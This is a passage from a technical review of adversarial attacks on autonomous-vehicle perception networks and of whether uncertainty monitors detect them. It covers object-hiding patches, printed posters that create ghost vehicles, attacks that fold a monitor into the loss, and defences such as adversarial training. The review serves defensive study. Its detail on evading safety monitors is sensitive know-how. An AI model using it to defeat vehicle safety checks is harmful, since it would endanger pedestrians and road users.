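Dropout and ensembles are therefore close to useless as obstacle monitors on this benchmark, even without an attack. Shoeb and colleagues attribute the poor results of uncertainty methods to networks being overconfident about classes they have never seen. RbA, which has the best result in the table, measures whether a pixel belongs to any known class, and its training images included unfamiliar objects pasted into street scenes. Such training also helps simple scores. On a newer network, it cut the share of ordinary pixels flagged by an entropy score from 4.3% to 1.0%, although the network became about two percentage points worse at segmenting familiar classes.

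Published attacks on these obstacle scores are hard to find. Scores that separate clean images well may be harder to suppress, but they aren't necessarily robust. Zeng and colleagues attacked classifiers that detected unfamiliar images almost perfectly, and small changes to the images often made the classifiers confident. A similar attack on a crate would raise the probability of "road" at each of the crate's pixels.

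### When the object has no score

Object detectors predict many more boxes than they report. YOLO, a widely used family of detectors, lays a grid over the image and predicts several boxes for each cell. Each box has an objectness score, the probability that it contains any object, and a probability for each class. The box's final score is the product of the two. The software then discards low-scoring boxes and duplicates. In *AdROD*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) follow common practice and discard boxes that score below 0.3. Only the remaining boxes reach the planner, and a monitor usually gets uncertainty scores only for those.

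In *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use "object vanishing" for attacks that make the detector miss objects, which they say an attacker can do by lowering the objectness of the candidate boxes. The table shows how this affects a monitor in a scene with three objects. Entropy is calculated in nats for a yes-or-no outcome, with the box's score as the probability of "yes".

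| Object | Score, clean | Entropy, clean | Score, attacked | Entropy, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Parked van | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| Pedestrian, half hidden | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.25 | no box |
| Average of reported boxes | | 0.40 | | 0.26 |
| Highest of reported boxes | | 0.69 | | 0.33 |

If the vehicle slows down when average uncertainty exceeds 0.35 nats, it slows down for the clean scene but drives on in the attacked one. The attack lowers the average by removing the one object for which high uncertainty was warranted.

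Hiding a pedestrian from a detector is easier than fooling a classifier, where the attacker has to push the image well past the decision boundary before the entropy falls again. At a score of 0.25, the pedestrian's entropy would still be 0.56, but the software has already deleted the box. The attacker therefore doesn't have to push the image as far or include uncertainty in the loss.

The effect on the average depends on which object vanishes. If the attack hid the car ahead instead, the average would rise to 0.51, because the easy box would no longer offset the difficult one. The monitor would brake because of the higher average, without having detected that a car was missing. If the pedestrian were the only object in the scene, hiding them would leave an empty list, the same output as for an empty road. Braunegg and colleagues acknowledge this limit for their dropout check on APRICOT's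 patches, which can't handle attackers who produce no false detection.

### Patches that hide objects

Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019) showed in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection* that a patch can hide objects it doesn't touch. Fast detectors such as YOLO process the whole image at once, so distant parts of the scene can influence each box. The group pasted a 100×100-pixel patch into the top-left corner of 416×416-pixel images, covering less than 6% of the area, and used only images in which no object of the chosen class overlapped the patch. They optimised the patch to lower the probability of that class wherever an object of the class was present.

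They measured the damage in average precision, a score out of 100 that rises as a detector finds more of the real objects and ranks them above its false detections. A patch can lower this score just by causing false detections, so they ignored those at the patch itself. Averaged over the 20 PASCAL VOC classes, YOLOv2's score fell from 76.0 to 55.4. White patches and random noise had no such effect.

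The attacker doesn't need to know the scene in advance. One patch per class, trained on half of the images, reduced average precision on the other half from 76.9 to 56.2. On KITTI, a dataset recorded from a car, patches of this kind reduced it from 59.0 to 31.8 for cars and from 51.7 to 34.2 for people. A further test supports the explanation that the attack works through context. The patch had no effect on a network with smaller filters in its later layers, where each box depended on a smaller part of the image, but that network's average precision on clean images was only 59.6.

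These patches leave a trace that a monitor could use. They lower the class probability without targeting objectness, so the detector may still be sure that the box contains something while no class scores highly. But the group also tested a version that targeted objectness, with the patch tuned separately for each image. It reduced average precision from 76.0 to 58.5, so the attacker lost little by removing the trace. The group reported only average precision and did not measure uncertainty. They also kept boxes with scores as low as 0.005, so some objects they counted as detected would never reach a planner that discards everything below 0.3.

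Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *DPATCH*, trained a patch to make the detector focus only on the patch. A small patch in the corner of the image reduced Faster R-CNN's average precision from 75.1 to about 1. In four example images, the detector reported a television where the patch was, with a probability between 0.997 and 1.000, and no other object. The entropy of such a box is at most about 0.03 nats, so a monitor that averaged entropy over boxes would register almost perfect confidence. Liu and colleagues evaluated the attack by average precision, though, and didn't design it to pass a monitor.

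Hiding an object also seems to be easier than giving it a harmless label. *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) reports tests of patches on the hulls of uncrewed boats. Patches made with full access to the camera detector hid 18% of the boats from a small YOLO model and 23% from a large one, out of only about 35 images each. They never made the detector report a boat as something harmless. If a patch hides the boat, a box-based monitor has nothing to score.

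Attackers who can change every pixel do even better. In *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors*, Phuc, Vuong and colleagues (2024) changed images to disturb the detectors' confidence scores. They report success rates of up to 100% with full access to the detector and up to 98% without full access.

### What could still notice the missing object

The simplest remedy is to keep boxes with lower scores. Wu and colleagues point out that this also brings back false detections, because objects under attack and ordinary background errors both tend to have low scores. A monitor could also look for signs of the object outside the list of boxes:

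- Pixel scores: a separate segmentation network may still label some of the area as a person, or at least be uncertain about it.
- Reconstruction: some obstacle detectors rebuild the image from its predicted labels and compare it with the original. If the network has labelled a pedestrian as road, the rebuilt image shows road where the photograph shows a person. Shoeb and colleagues warn that this is slow.
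- Tracking: a box that was there for several frames and suddenly disappears is suspicious. Wu and colleagues use such disappearances to switch on a more expensive defence. The check can't help if the patch hides the object from the first frame in which it is visible.
- Another sensor: radar would still register a boat that a patch had hidden from the camera. *When appearance and motion disagree* assumes a check that flags such a radar track.

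Other monitors learn to predict from the detector's internal activations when it has missed an object. *TRIM* (2026) calls missed objects a silent failure because the planner gets no sign of them. Its monitor tracks activation statistics over several frames, and on the driving dataset nuScenes it recognised failures better than a matching single-frame monitor. *LFA* (2026) notes that earlier monitors learned to predict the detector's average precision for the whole frame, which can hide a single missed object. Its training labels instead mark a frame as an error if the detector missed even one object.

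These monitors learn from ordinary mistakes, such as those caused by bad weather or partly hidden objects, and an attack may leave different traces. An attacker can also add the monitor to the loss. Saha and colleagues trained a separate network to recognise images containing their patch, and it was right about 98% of the time. After they added this network to the optimisation, it recognised only about 6% of the patched images, and the patch hid objects almost as well as before. That network looked at the image rather than the detector's activations, but an attacker would use the same method against a monitor.

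### Detectors that report uncertainty

Disagreement is harder to measure in an ensemble of detectors than in an ensemble of classifiers, because the detectors may not report the same boxes. Suppose two of five detectors find a pedestrian with a score of 0.8 and the other three find nothing. If the software compares only the reported boxes, the standard deviation of the scores is zero. If it counts each miss as a score of zero, the standard deviation is 0.39 and the disagreement is obvious. If an attack fools all five detectors into giving the same false result, the standard deviation is zero with either method.

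Wu and colleagues use this kind of disagreement in a defence that generates new detectors for every frame. A small network turns random numbers into changes to the weights of a YOLO detector, and the system runs ten of the resulting detectors on the same image. It uses the variance of their objectness scores to distinguish an object under attack from an ordinary false detection. Running ten detectors is slow on a vehicle's hardware. On one embedded computer, the speed fell from 66.9 frames per second with one detector to 5.4 with ten.

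Wu and colleagues assume that their strongest attacker knows everything except the random numbers, so the patch has to work on detectors the attacker has never seen. Carlini and Wagner had the same problem with dropout and solved it by fooling many random networks at once. The attacker may not need to target the variance, since a patch that hides the object from all ten detectors also makes their outputs agree.

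Lidar sensors measure distances with laser pulses and return a cloud of points. Some networks that detect objects in these clouds also estimate uncertainty. The detector in *Leveraging Heteroscedastic Aleatoric Uncertainties for Robust Real-Time LiDAR 3D Object Detection* (2018) predicts how noisy its outputs are, which improved its average precision by up to 9%. The network in *LiDAR-MIMO* (Pitropov, Huang and colleagues, 2022) produces uncertainty estimates comparable to those of dropout and ensembles, and can run twice as fast.

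Lidar detectors are vulnerable to ordinary attacks. Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, found that recent models are as vulnerable as older ones. Their evaluation covers wrong classes, position errors and distance from the vehicle, among other factors, but not uncertainty. Attacks that target a lidar detector's predictions and uncertainty together seem to be missing from the literature.

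The closest work is on a different lidar task. In *Probabilistic Segmentation for Robust Field of View Estimation*, Hallyburton, Hunt and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict which areas around a vehicle its lidar can see. Other systems need this to decide whether a missing object is suspicious or just hidden behind a building. The attacker injects up to 150 false points, either in clusters or scattered across the scene. The researchers ran the network repeatedly with dropout and measured its uncertainty as the standard deviation of its predictions in each cell of a map. Attacks that weren't in the training data raised this uncertainty significantly, so they use it to detect attacks. As in the early tests on digits, neither of the two attacks in their threat model tries to keep the uncertainty low.

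### Depth

Some vehicles and robots estimate the distance to every pixel from a single camera image. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation*, made a network estimate that a chosen object, such as a car, was three to four times its true distance away, for example 80 metres instead of 20. Patches work less consistently. Those in *Adversarial Patch Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation Networks* (2020) caused large errors in one network but had a limited effect on another. Suryanto and colleagues' manhole patch caused an average depth error of 43% and affected an area more than twice its size. They didn't measure uncertainty for this task either.

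Depth networks can report uncertainty by predicting two numbers per pixel, a distance μ and a spread σ. Training typically minimises

(d − μ)² / (2σ²) + ½ log σ²

where d is the true distance. The network learns to predict a large σ where its errors tend to be large. A joint attack would push μ towards a false distance while keeping σ small. This may well be easier than the same attack on a classifier, because there is no class boundary between 20 and 80 metres at which the network has to become uncertain. The network could pass through every distance in between with σ unchanged. If σ tends to grow with distance, a car that appears to be 80 metres away would have a larger σ, but a monitor would probably have to tolerate that for cars that really are far away.

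Published tests of such an attack are hard to find, but depth networks sometimes make large errors without warning even without an attack. *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models* (2025) compares five ways of estimating depth uncertainty. In one indoor image, a method that compares predictions for altered copies of the image assigned high uncertainty to the background but not to the back of a chair in the foreground, where the depth error was substantial.

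## Can a printed patch avoid raising the alarm?

An attacker who can't alter the image between the camera and the network has to change the scene, usually with a printed patch, and can't control how the camera records it. Several groups have printed patches that hide objects or make a detector report vehicles that aren't there. These patches work less reliably than the same designs pasted into image files. This makes them easier for an uncertainty monitor to catch, because a patch that only partly works leaves the detector uncertain. But no group seems to have printed a patch designed to keep the detector's uncertainty low.

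### From the image file to the camera

Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, measured how much of a patch's effect remains after printing. They optimised patches on a computer against two detectors, YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, for five objects: a car, a stop sign, a bottle, a cup and a potted plant. The detectors' average confidence in these objects was 0.97 without a patch, 0.66 with the patches pasted into the images, and 0.90 with the same patches printed and stuck on the objects.

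Printers reproduce colours imperfectly, and cameras add noise. Biton and colleagues report that 99% of pixels differed between the pasted patches and the printed ones, but 78% also differed between photographs of an unchanged scene taken 30 seconds apart, because the measure counts any difference, however small. The largest difference at any one pixel is more informative, and it averaged 221 brightness levels for the printed patches and 75 for the unchanged scene. A change of eight levels, the usual budget for pixel attacks, could easily disappear in that noise, which is why physical attackers use conspicuous patterns.

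The loss in printing a patch can turn a silent miss into one that raises the alarm. The table shows YOLOv3's confidence in the cup. The entropy formula and the 0.3 cutoff for boxes are the same as in the earlier pedestrian example.

| Cup | Confidence | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0.97 | 0.13 |
| Patch pasted into the image | 0.24 | no box |
| Same patch, printed | 0.58 | 0.68 |

The pasted patch hides the cup, so the monitor has no box to score. The printed patch leaves a box whose entropy is close to the maximum of 0.69, so the monitor would fire. The printed patches hardly worked against the car, the stop sign and the bottle, and YOLOv3's confidence stayed at 0.97 or higher.

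Biton and colleagues try to avoid the loss by optimising the patch in the scene itself. A projector shows the patch on the object, a camera photographs the result, and the software updates the patch and repeats the cycle. In one example, Faster R-CNN detected a cup with full confidence when the patch was printed but missed it completely when the patch was projected. The method needs a stationary object and a suitable surface to project onto, so it can't be used on most traffic.

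A camera sees a printed patch at distances, angles and light levels that change from frame to frame. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, tested 30 patches meant to hide people, in 540 photographs taken with a phone. The patches worked less well from farther away, where they fill fewer pixels, so the detector's average precision for people rose from about 60 to 85 as the camera moved back to nine metres. The patches also worked less well in brighter light. But the printed posters that Wang, He and colleagues (2025) tested in *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* worked best in sunlight and worst indoors. The two groups used different patches and detectors, so neither result shows how light affects patches in general.

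A patch also has to keep working while the vehicle moves because, as Wang and colleagues point out, a driving system will probably treat an object that appears in only one or two frames as sensor noise. The attacker usually doesn't know which network the vehicle runs.

### Training over many views

The usual way to prepare a patch for these conditions is to optimise it over many simulated views at once, a method called expectation over transformation. In its general form, the attacker looks for the patch δ that minimises

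E_x E_t [ L( f( t(x, δ) ) ) ]

where x is a scene, t is a random change of view such as a new size, angle or brightness, f is the detector, and L is low when the detector makes the error the attacker wants. At each step, the software draws a batch of scenes and views, inserts the patch into each, averages the gradients and adjusts the patch. The result should also work in views that the software never drew, provided that the simulated range covers the real one.

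Some simulations reproduce physical conditions more fully than others. In *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, Shekhar, Devkota and colleagues (2025) rescale and flip the street scene before pasting in the patch, so the patch always appears flat and at the same size, unlike in footage from a moving camera. Wang and colleagues calculate how a poster lying on the road would look from the vehicle's camera, vary its brightness and contrast, and add noise.

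An attacker can add terms to this objective, such as a penalty for conspicuous patterns, an average over several detectors, or an uncertainty score. The same printed surface has to satisfy all of them, and an average over views doesn't show where the patch fails. The three imaginary patches in the table have the same average pedestrian score over four views, so an objective that uses this score as its loss doesn't distinguish between them.

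| Patch | Pedestrian's score in four views | Average | Boxes reported | Highest entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | – |
| B | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.85 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.42 |
| C | 0.05, 0.05, 0.35, 0.55 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.69 |

Patch A hides the pedestrian in every view. With patch B, the detector detects the pedestrian in one view with high confidence. With patch C, it detects them in two views, both with low confidence. A monitor with a threshold of 0.5 nats raises an alarm only for patch C.

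Adding an entropy term to the loss would not be enough to turn patch C into patch A. Until the answer changes, the term works against the attacker, as it does in attacks on single images, so it would push the scores of 0.55 and 0.85 up towards confident detections. Feng and colleagues' two-stage attack avoids this conflict, but a printed patch may never change the answer in every view.

Tests of other added requirements suggest how much a patch might weaken if it also had to avoid raising the alarm. In Zheng and colleagues' digital tests, three patch designs that made no attempt to look natural cut the average precision for people to between 34 and 44, while two natural-looking designs left it at 71 and 73. Training a patch on an additional detector can also weaken it against one of the others. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*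 (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a patch trained on the detectors YOLOv5 and SSD lowered SSD's average precision to 21.0. Adding Faster R-CNN to the training made the patch work better against YOLOv5 but left SSD at 30.7.

### Ghost vehicles on the road

Wang and colleagues have the most detailed results for printed patches on a driving task. Their posters lie on the road and make a camera-based detector report a vehicle there. A generator network makes posters that look like ordinary road surface, so human drivers are less likely to notice them, and a second stage adapts the poster to a particular scene.

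In digital tests on nuScenes, the posters produced a ghost vehicle in 37% to 63% of attempts, depending on the detector. The natural look weakened the attack. Against the detector BEVDet, an earlier, more conspicuous poster succeeded 91% of the time with one design for all scenes, while the road-like posters succeeded 63% of the time when adapted to each scene and 23% when not. But the road-like posters were harder to defend against. After Wang and colleagues briefly retrained the detectors on images containing the posters, the conspicuous one succeeded less than 2% of the time and the road-like ones still succeeded about 20% of the time.

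For the printed test, the group built a platform with a front camera and trained a detector for it. The poster produced a ghost in 49% of cases in sunlight, 28% in shade and 20% indoors. It still worked in 40% of cases when wrinkled and in 44% when partly covered. The attackers had trained the detector themselves, so these rates don't show what would happen on a vehicle whose detector they had never seen.

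Wang and colleagues didn't measure uncertainty, and their success criterion makes it hard to estimate. In the digital tests, a ghost counted as a success if the detector's confidence was above 0.1 and the box lay within two metres of the poster's centre. Software that discards boxes with confidence below 0.3 would delete some of these ghosts, and others could survive with scores that a monitor would flag.

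In one of their control tests, posters showing a photograph of a real vehicle also produced ghosts, in up to 45% of attempts on one detector, compared with 49% for the optimised poster. A monitor that relies on uncertainty scores may miss these ghosts, because high confidence is reasonable for a picture of a car and no uncertainty score is designed to detect that the car is only a flat image.

Zhu and colleagues printed their patches too, and photographed them outdoors on vehicles and indoors near people. They describe the success rates as high but show only example images, so readers can't tell how often the patches worked. They also report lower detection confidence as a sign of a successful attack, but lower confidence in a box the detector still reports is a disadvantage for an attacker who has to pass a monitor.

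### Detectors and segmentation networks the attacker has not seen

Patches trained against one segmentation network work on new images but barely affect other networks. Shekhar and colleagues trained a separate patch against each of seven networks on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, and tried every patch on every network. They measured accuracy by mean intersection over union (mIoU), which compares the predicted and true areas of each class and averages over classes. The patch trained on BiSeNetV2 cut that network's mIoU from 68 to 30 out of 100. No patch lowered another network's mIoU by more than about 0.2 points compared with random noise. The patches didn't transfer even among the three networks that were different sizes of the same design.

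Training a patch on several networks at once helps it work on networks it was not trained on. Zhu and colleagues' main patch, trained on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, lowered the average precision of the unseen SSD to 32 on COCO, a benchmark of everyday photographs, compared with 57 for a plain grey patch. For segmentation, Aggarwal, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *OmniPatch*, trained a patch on one convolutional network and one transformer, a type of network that relates distant parts of an image to each other. It lowered the mIoU of four unseen networks by 10% to 17% of its original value, while one of Shekhar and colleagues' patches had almost no effect on those networks.

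Aggarwal and colleagues also use uncertainty to position the patch. They compute the entropy of a substitute network's predictions on clean street scenes and place the patch in a region where it is highest, reasoning that the network's decisions are most fragile there. This worked better than a central or random position. An attacker can therefore use an uncertainty map to find where a small change would do the most damage, even if the map comes from a different network than the one under attack.

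A monitor would give those regions high uncertainty scores even without a patch. Aggarwal and colleagues measured only segmentation accuracy, so it is unknown whether their patch raises or lowers those scores. It would probably raise them, because one term in their loss breaks up the outlines between classes, where uncertainty is usually high. The patch is also conspicuous, and they left printed tests to future work.

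### Hiding from a patch detector

Researchers have also tested digital patches against detectors that look for the patch itself. This resembles a joint attack, since the patch has to fool the perception network without triggering the detector.

In an early attempt to make patches less noticeable, Zhu, Su and colleagues (*You Cannot Easily Catch Me*, 2021) optimised a patch's shape, position and texture together, with penalties for size and for contrast with the surrounding image. They then trained a small network to tell patched images from clean ones. For patches aimed at Faster R-CNN, its accuracy fell from 87.5% on an older patch to 73.1% on the new one. For patches aimed at YOLOv3, it fell from 75.0% to 62.5%. Guessing would score 50%. They didn't include this network in the attack's loss. They fitted each patch to one image and tested it only digitally, without the training over many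 views that a printed patch needs.

Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg (2025) tested their detector, *SpaNN*, against an attacker who uses it to design the patch. Adversarial patches tend to produce dense clumps of strong activity in a network's first layer. Most detectors that look for these clumps use a fixed cutoff for "strong", and an attacker can try to keep the activity below it. SpaNN applies twenty cutoffs, groups the active points at each one, and uses a small network to detect a patch from how the groups change. On photographs of people, it correctly classified about 90% of images, counting clean ones and those where the patch had worked.

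The attacker in this test minimised a weighted sum of two losses, one for hiding people from YOLOv2 and one for SpaNN's detection score. Byrd Victorica and colleagues trained five patches at each of seven weights. Patches trained with more weight on evading SpaNN hid fewer people, and their ability to hide people fell faster than SpaNN's detection rate. The researchers conclude that SpaNN is robust to this attacker. The detection rate includes patches that no longer hide anyone, so some of the patches that SpaNN missed were probably harmless.

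The attack may have been weak, though, because SpaNN turns activations into zeros and ones and then clusters them, which normally leaves little useful gradient. A better search, perhaps in two stages like Feng and colleagues', might find patches that both hide people and evade SpaNN.

Zheng and colleagues compared eleven defences against patches that hide people, and attacked several of them using knowledge of how they work. The attacks easily bypassed SAC, which trains a network to outline patches so that they can be removed. PAD (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2024) was largely unaffected. It needs no examples of patches, and instead looks for regions that share little information with their surroundings and react differently when the image is compressed again. A general-purpose segmentation network then outlines these regions exactly, and PAD fills them with black.

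Zheng and colleagues attribute PAD's resistance to its complexity, which makes gradients for an adaptive attack hard to obtain. This is weak evidence of robustness. Carlini and Wagner's first attack on dropout, for example, also failed because of optimisation problems, but their second succeeded. An attacker might get past PAD by replacing the segmentation step with a simpler approximation.

PAD also did worse on printed patches. Jing and colleagues report improvements over earlier defences in both digital and physical tests, but several other defences did better than PAD on Zheng and colleagues' photographs. PAD tended to classify people as patches and black them out, so the detector couldn't find them. One possible cause is that the compression cue is weaker for a printed patch, because the camera records it together with its surroundings. PAD also took about 30 seconds per image, far too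 long for a moving vehicle.

The defences that held up for a better reason look for properties the patch needs in order to work. Z-Mask looks for unusually strong network activity, and Jedi looks for image regions with very complex texture. According to Zheng and colleagues, an attacker who suppresses these properties also weakens the patch. SpaNN probably benefits from the same effect.

An uncertainty monitor doesn't have this advantage against a patch that hides objects, because a stronger patch is more likely to leave no box to score. Results for patch detectors may therefore overstate how hard it is to get a hiding patch past an uncertainty monitor.

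### The missing experiment

Searches found no study that trains a printed patch against both an object detector and the uncertainty of its ensemble or dropout version. The printed patches described above target only the detector's answer, and the joint attacks in earlier sections change pixels in image files. The dropout check on APRICOT's printed patches comes closest, but those patches weren't designed to pass it. The lack of a study doesn't show that such an attack would fail.

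The ensemble would make the attack harder, since the patch would have to hide the object from nearly every member in nearly every view. Zhu and colleagues' results with a third detector suggest that hiding an object from one model can make it harder to hide from another, although ensemble members are usually more alike than YOLOv5, SSD and Faster R-CNN are.

The monitor might also detect the attack as the vehicle approaches. From far away, the patch is too small to matter and the detector reports the pedestrian, but once the vehicle is close enough for the patch to work, the pedestrian disappears. Between those distances, the score has to fall through the middle range, where entropy is highest. If that takes three metres at 10 metres per second, a camera running at 30 frames per second records about nine uncertain frames. There would be no such warning if the pedestrian stepped out from behind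 a parked van, already within the patch's range. Published tests with printed patches mostly report success rates or average precision over separate photographs, which don't show how the score changes during an approach.

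## Which defences hold when the attacker knows them?

An uncertainty monitor only has to reject an attacked image, which seems easier than recognising the pedestrian in it. But a theorem by the computer scientist Florian Tramèr shows that, at least for attacks that alter every pixel slightly, a monitor can withstand changes at most twice as large as a network could. Better monitors therefore depend largely on networks that are harder to fool. Adversarial training, the main method for making such networks, also gives the uncertainty score some protection.

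### What a good monitor would imply

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) considers classifiers that may reject an image instead of labelling it, like a network with an entropy threshold. Such a classifier is robust on an image at budget ε if it labels the clean image correctly and, for every change within the budget, either gives the right label or rejects. If the network labels the clean image correctly, a joint attack within the budget can succeed exactly when the classifier is not robust on that image.

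The theorem is that anyone who has a classifier that can reject images and is robust at distance ε can build another one that never rejects and is robust at ε/2 on at least as many images. Suppose the monitored network is robust at 8/255, and an attacker has changed an image of a pedestrian by 4/255. If the monitor accepts the image, the new classifier uses its label. If not, the new classifier searches all images within 4/255 of the attacked one for an image that the monitor accepts, and uses that image's label. The search always succeeds, because the original photograph is in range and the monitor accepts it. The image it finds is at most 4/255 + 4/255 = 8/255 from the original, and within that distance the monitor accepts only the right label, so the new classifier returns "pedestrian".

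This search would take far too long on a real network for the construction to be used on a vehicle. But researchers can use it to check claims about monitors against results for ordinary classifiers, which have been attacked much more thoroughly. When Tramèr wrote, the best CIFAR-10 classifier trained without extra data resisted changes of 4/255 on about 79% of images. A claim that a monitor achieves 90% at 8/255 therefore implies a classifier far better than any that existed.

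Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied a classifier more robust than the best one known. For one CIFAR-10 detector, the claimed rates were 5% errors on clean images, 20% false alarms and 19% missed attacks, at a total change ‖δ‖₂ of 4. Even if these failures never overlap, the detector would be robust on at least 100 − 5 − 20 − 19 = 56% of images. The best known classifier was robust on 10% at a total change of 2. The 12 also include the dropout detector that Carlini and Wagner defeated.

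The theorem leaves open the possibility of robust monitors, because a classifier with unlimited computing time might be more robust than current ones, and then a monitor could be too. Tramèr considers this unlikely. Adversarially trained networks already classify every attacked CIFAR-10 training image correctly but still fail on many new images, which suggests a shortage of data rather than computing power.

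The proof doesn't cover patches, because it relies on adding up distances. If an attacker places a patch on the left of the image, the search might add another on the right. The result then differs from the original by two patches, and a monitor that is robust to any single patch may accept it with the wrong label. The proof also assumes that every image has a correct label, so it doesn't apply to a crate on the road that belongs to none of the network's classes.

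### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training replaces the usual training images with attacked ones. For each batch, the software runs PGD against the network in its current state, then adjusts the weights so that the network labels the attacked images correctly. In symbols, it looks for weights θ that solve

min over θ of E[ max over δ within ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

where the inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. Each update needs several extra passes through the network to compute the attack, but the finished network runs as fast as any other.

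This limits the joint attack, because the attack must change the label to make the network wrong. The strongest CIFAR-10 network in the comparison below still labels 71% of images correctly under the best known attacks at 8/255. An attacker can therefore make it wrong and confident on at most 29% of images, and probably fewer, because the monitor may reject some of them.

The effect of adversarial training on the uncertainty score is less obvious. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024) studied it in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, a follow-up to the 2023 paper that introduced the stabilising attack. They define the uncertainty span of an image as the highest entropy an attacker can reach within the budget minus the lowest. A short span means the attacker has little control over the score.

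Their theoretical argument concerns two classes. Let z be the true probability of the first class for a given image. Ordinary training with plenty of data leads the network to output z. If an attacker can shift the output by β in either direction, adversarial training leads it to output

α = z − β(2z − 1)

which is closer to one half. With z = 0.95 and β = 0.3, the network outputs 0.68 instead of 0.95, and its entropy is 0.63 nats instead of 0.20. Ledda and colleagues conclude that the attacker has to reduce the entropy further to get below a given threshold.

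But by the same formula, the attacker can push the output from 0.68 up to 0.98, where the entropy is only 0.10 nats, lower than the ordinary network's entropy on the clean image. A high starting entropy therefore doesn't protect the monitor by itself. The protection comes from a small β, and experiments are needed to show whether training produces one.

### The span in practice

Ledda and colleagues measured the span of 23 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of networks trained to resist attacks. They attacked 8,000 images from CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and 8,000 from ImageNet with a budget of 4/255, using 150 PGD steps. The table shows some of the results. If the entropies are in nats, as the formula suggests, the maximum is 2.3 for CIFAR-10 and 6.9 for ImageNet.

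| Network | Dataset | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked | Mean span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (Addepalli 2022) | CIFAR-10 | 86% | 52% | 0.34 |
| RaWideResNet-70-16 (Peng 2023) | CIFAR-10 | 93% | 71% | 0.37 |
| ResNet-50 (Engstrom 2019) | CIFAR-10 | 87% | 49% | 0.82 |
| WideResNet-28-10 (Xu 2023) | CIFAR-10 | 94% | 64% | 0.92 |
| ConvNeXt-L (Liu 2023) | ImageNet | 78% | 58% | 1.35 |
| Swin-L (Liu 2023) | ImageNet | 79% | 60% | 1.80 |
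| ResNet-50 (Engstrom 2019) | ImageNet | 63% | 29% | 2.27 |

Accuracy under attack is a poor guide to how far an attacker can move a network's entropy. Xu's network resists attacks on the label much better than Addepalli's, but an attacker can move its entropy almost three times as far. Someone choosing a network for a monitored system should therefore measure both accuracy under attack and the range of entropy an attacker can reach.

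The comparison includes no network without adversarial training, so it doesn't show directly how much the training shortens the span. The best evidence for a benefit comes from unfamiliar images. Ledda and colleagues mixed 800 images from ten CIFAR-100 classes into the CIFAR-10 images and attacked only the unfamiliar ones, to make them look familiar. For five of the six networks, the AUC of the entropy score fell from between 0.82 and 0.84 to between 0.64 and 0.68 at 8/255, which is weak but still better than chance. The same group's earlier attacks had pushed the uncertainty of unfamiliar images below that of familiar ones. For the sixth, Xu's network, the AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.35.

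Adversarially trained networks tend to do worse on clean images. The fifteen CIFAR-10 networks classify between 80% and 94% of clean images correctly, compared with about 95% for the ordinary network in Galil and El-Yaniv's example. Many of the better ones needed extra or synthetic training data. Most are also underconfident. Addepalli's network has one of the shortest spans, but its accuracy on clean images exceeds its confidence by 39 percentage points. An engineer using such a network has to set the threshold high or accept constant false alarms.

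Some of the networks also do badly on clearly unfamiliar images. Before any attack, the entropy of one of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks was higher for a handwritten digit than for a CIFAR-10 photograph in only 60% of comparisons, so an attacker would hardly need to do anything to get a digit past a monitor that relies on entropy.

All of these results use the entropy of a single network. Ledda and colleagues left out disagreement between networks because robust Bayesian networks are hard to find, and they tested only small changes to whole images. They lowered the entropy with the stabilising attack, so the span measures how far an attacker can move the entropy, not how often the attacker can also make the answer wrong.

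### Attacks on confidence alone

*Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) tested defences designed specifically for the confidence score. A network is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so it should be right on about 80% of the images to which it gives 80% confidence. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of images with similar confidence.

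Some attacks change a network's confidence but leave every predicted label unchanged. One lowers confidence, another raises it, and a third sets it to a random target. The strongest raises confidence in wrong answers and lowers it in right ones, as Galil and El-Yaniv's attack does. At its limit, this attack gives every right answer a confidence of 1/K and every wrong answer a confidence of 1, where K is the number of classes. If the network gets a share q of its answers right, the calibration error is then q(1 − 1/K) + (1 − q), or 1 − q/K.

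The attacker doesn't need the network's parameters, because the black-box version of the attack tries changes and keeps those that move the confidence in the desired direction. On a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100, with 88% accuracy, the strongest attack raised the calibration error from 0.05 to 0.61, and half of the images needed about 42 queries or fewer.

For a vehicle, the attack that only raises confidence is the worst of the four, although its error of 0.12 looks mild by this measure. It increased the average confidence from 91.6% to 99.6% while 12% of the answers stayed wrong. Even if the wrong answers accounted for the entire 0.4-point shortfall from 100%, their average confidence would be about 97%, so a monitor would accept almost all of them.

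Obadinma and colleagues proposed two defences. One of them, calibration attack adversarial training, trains the network only on images from their own attacks. Those attacks distort confidence without changing the predicted label, so there is little reason to expect this training to protect against a joint attack.

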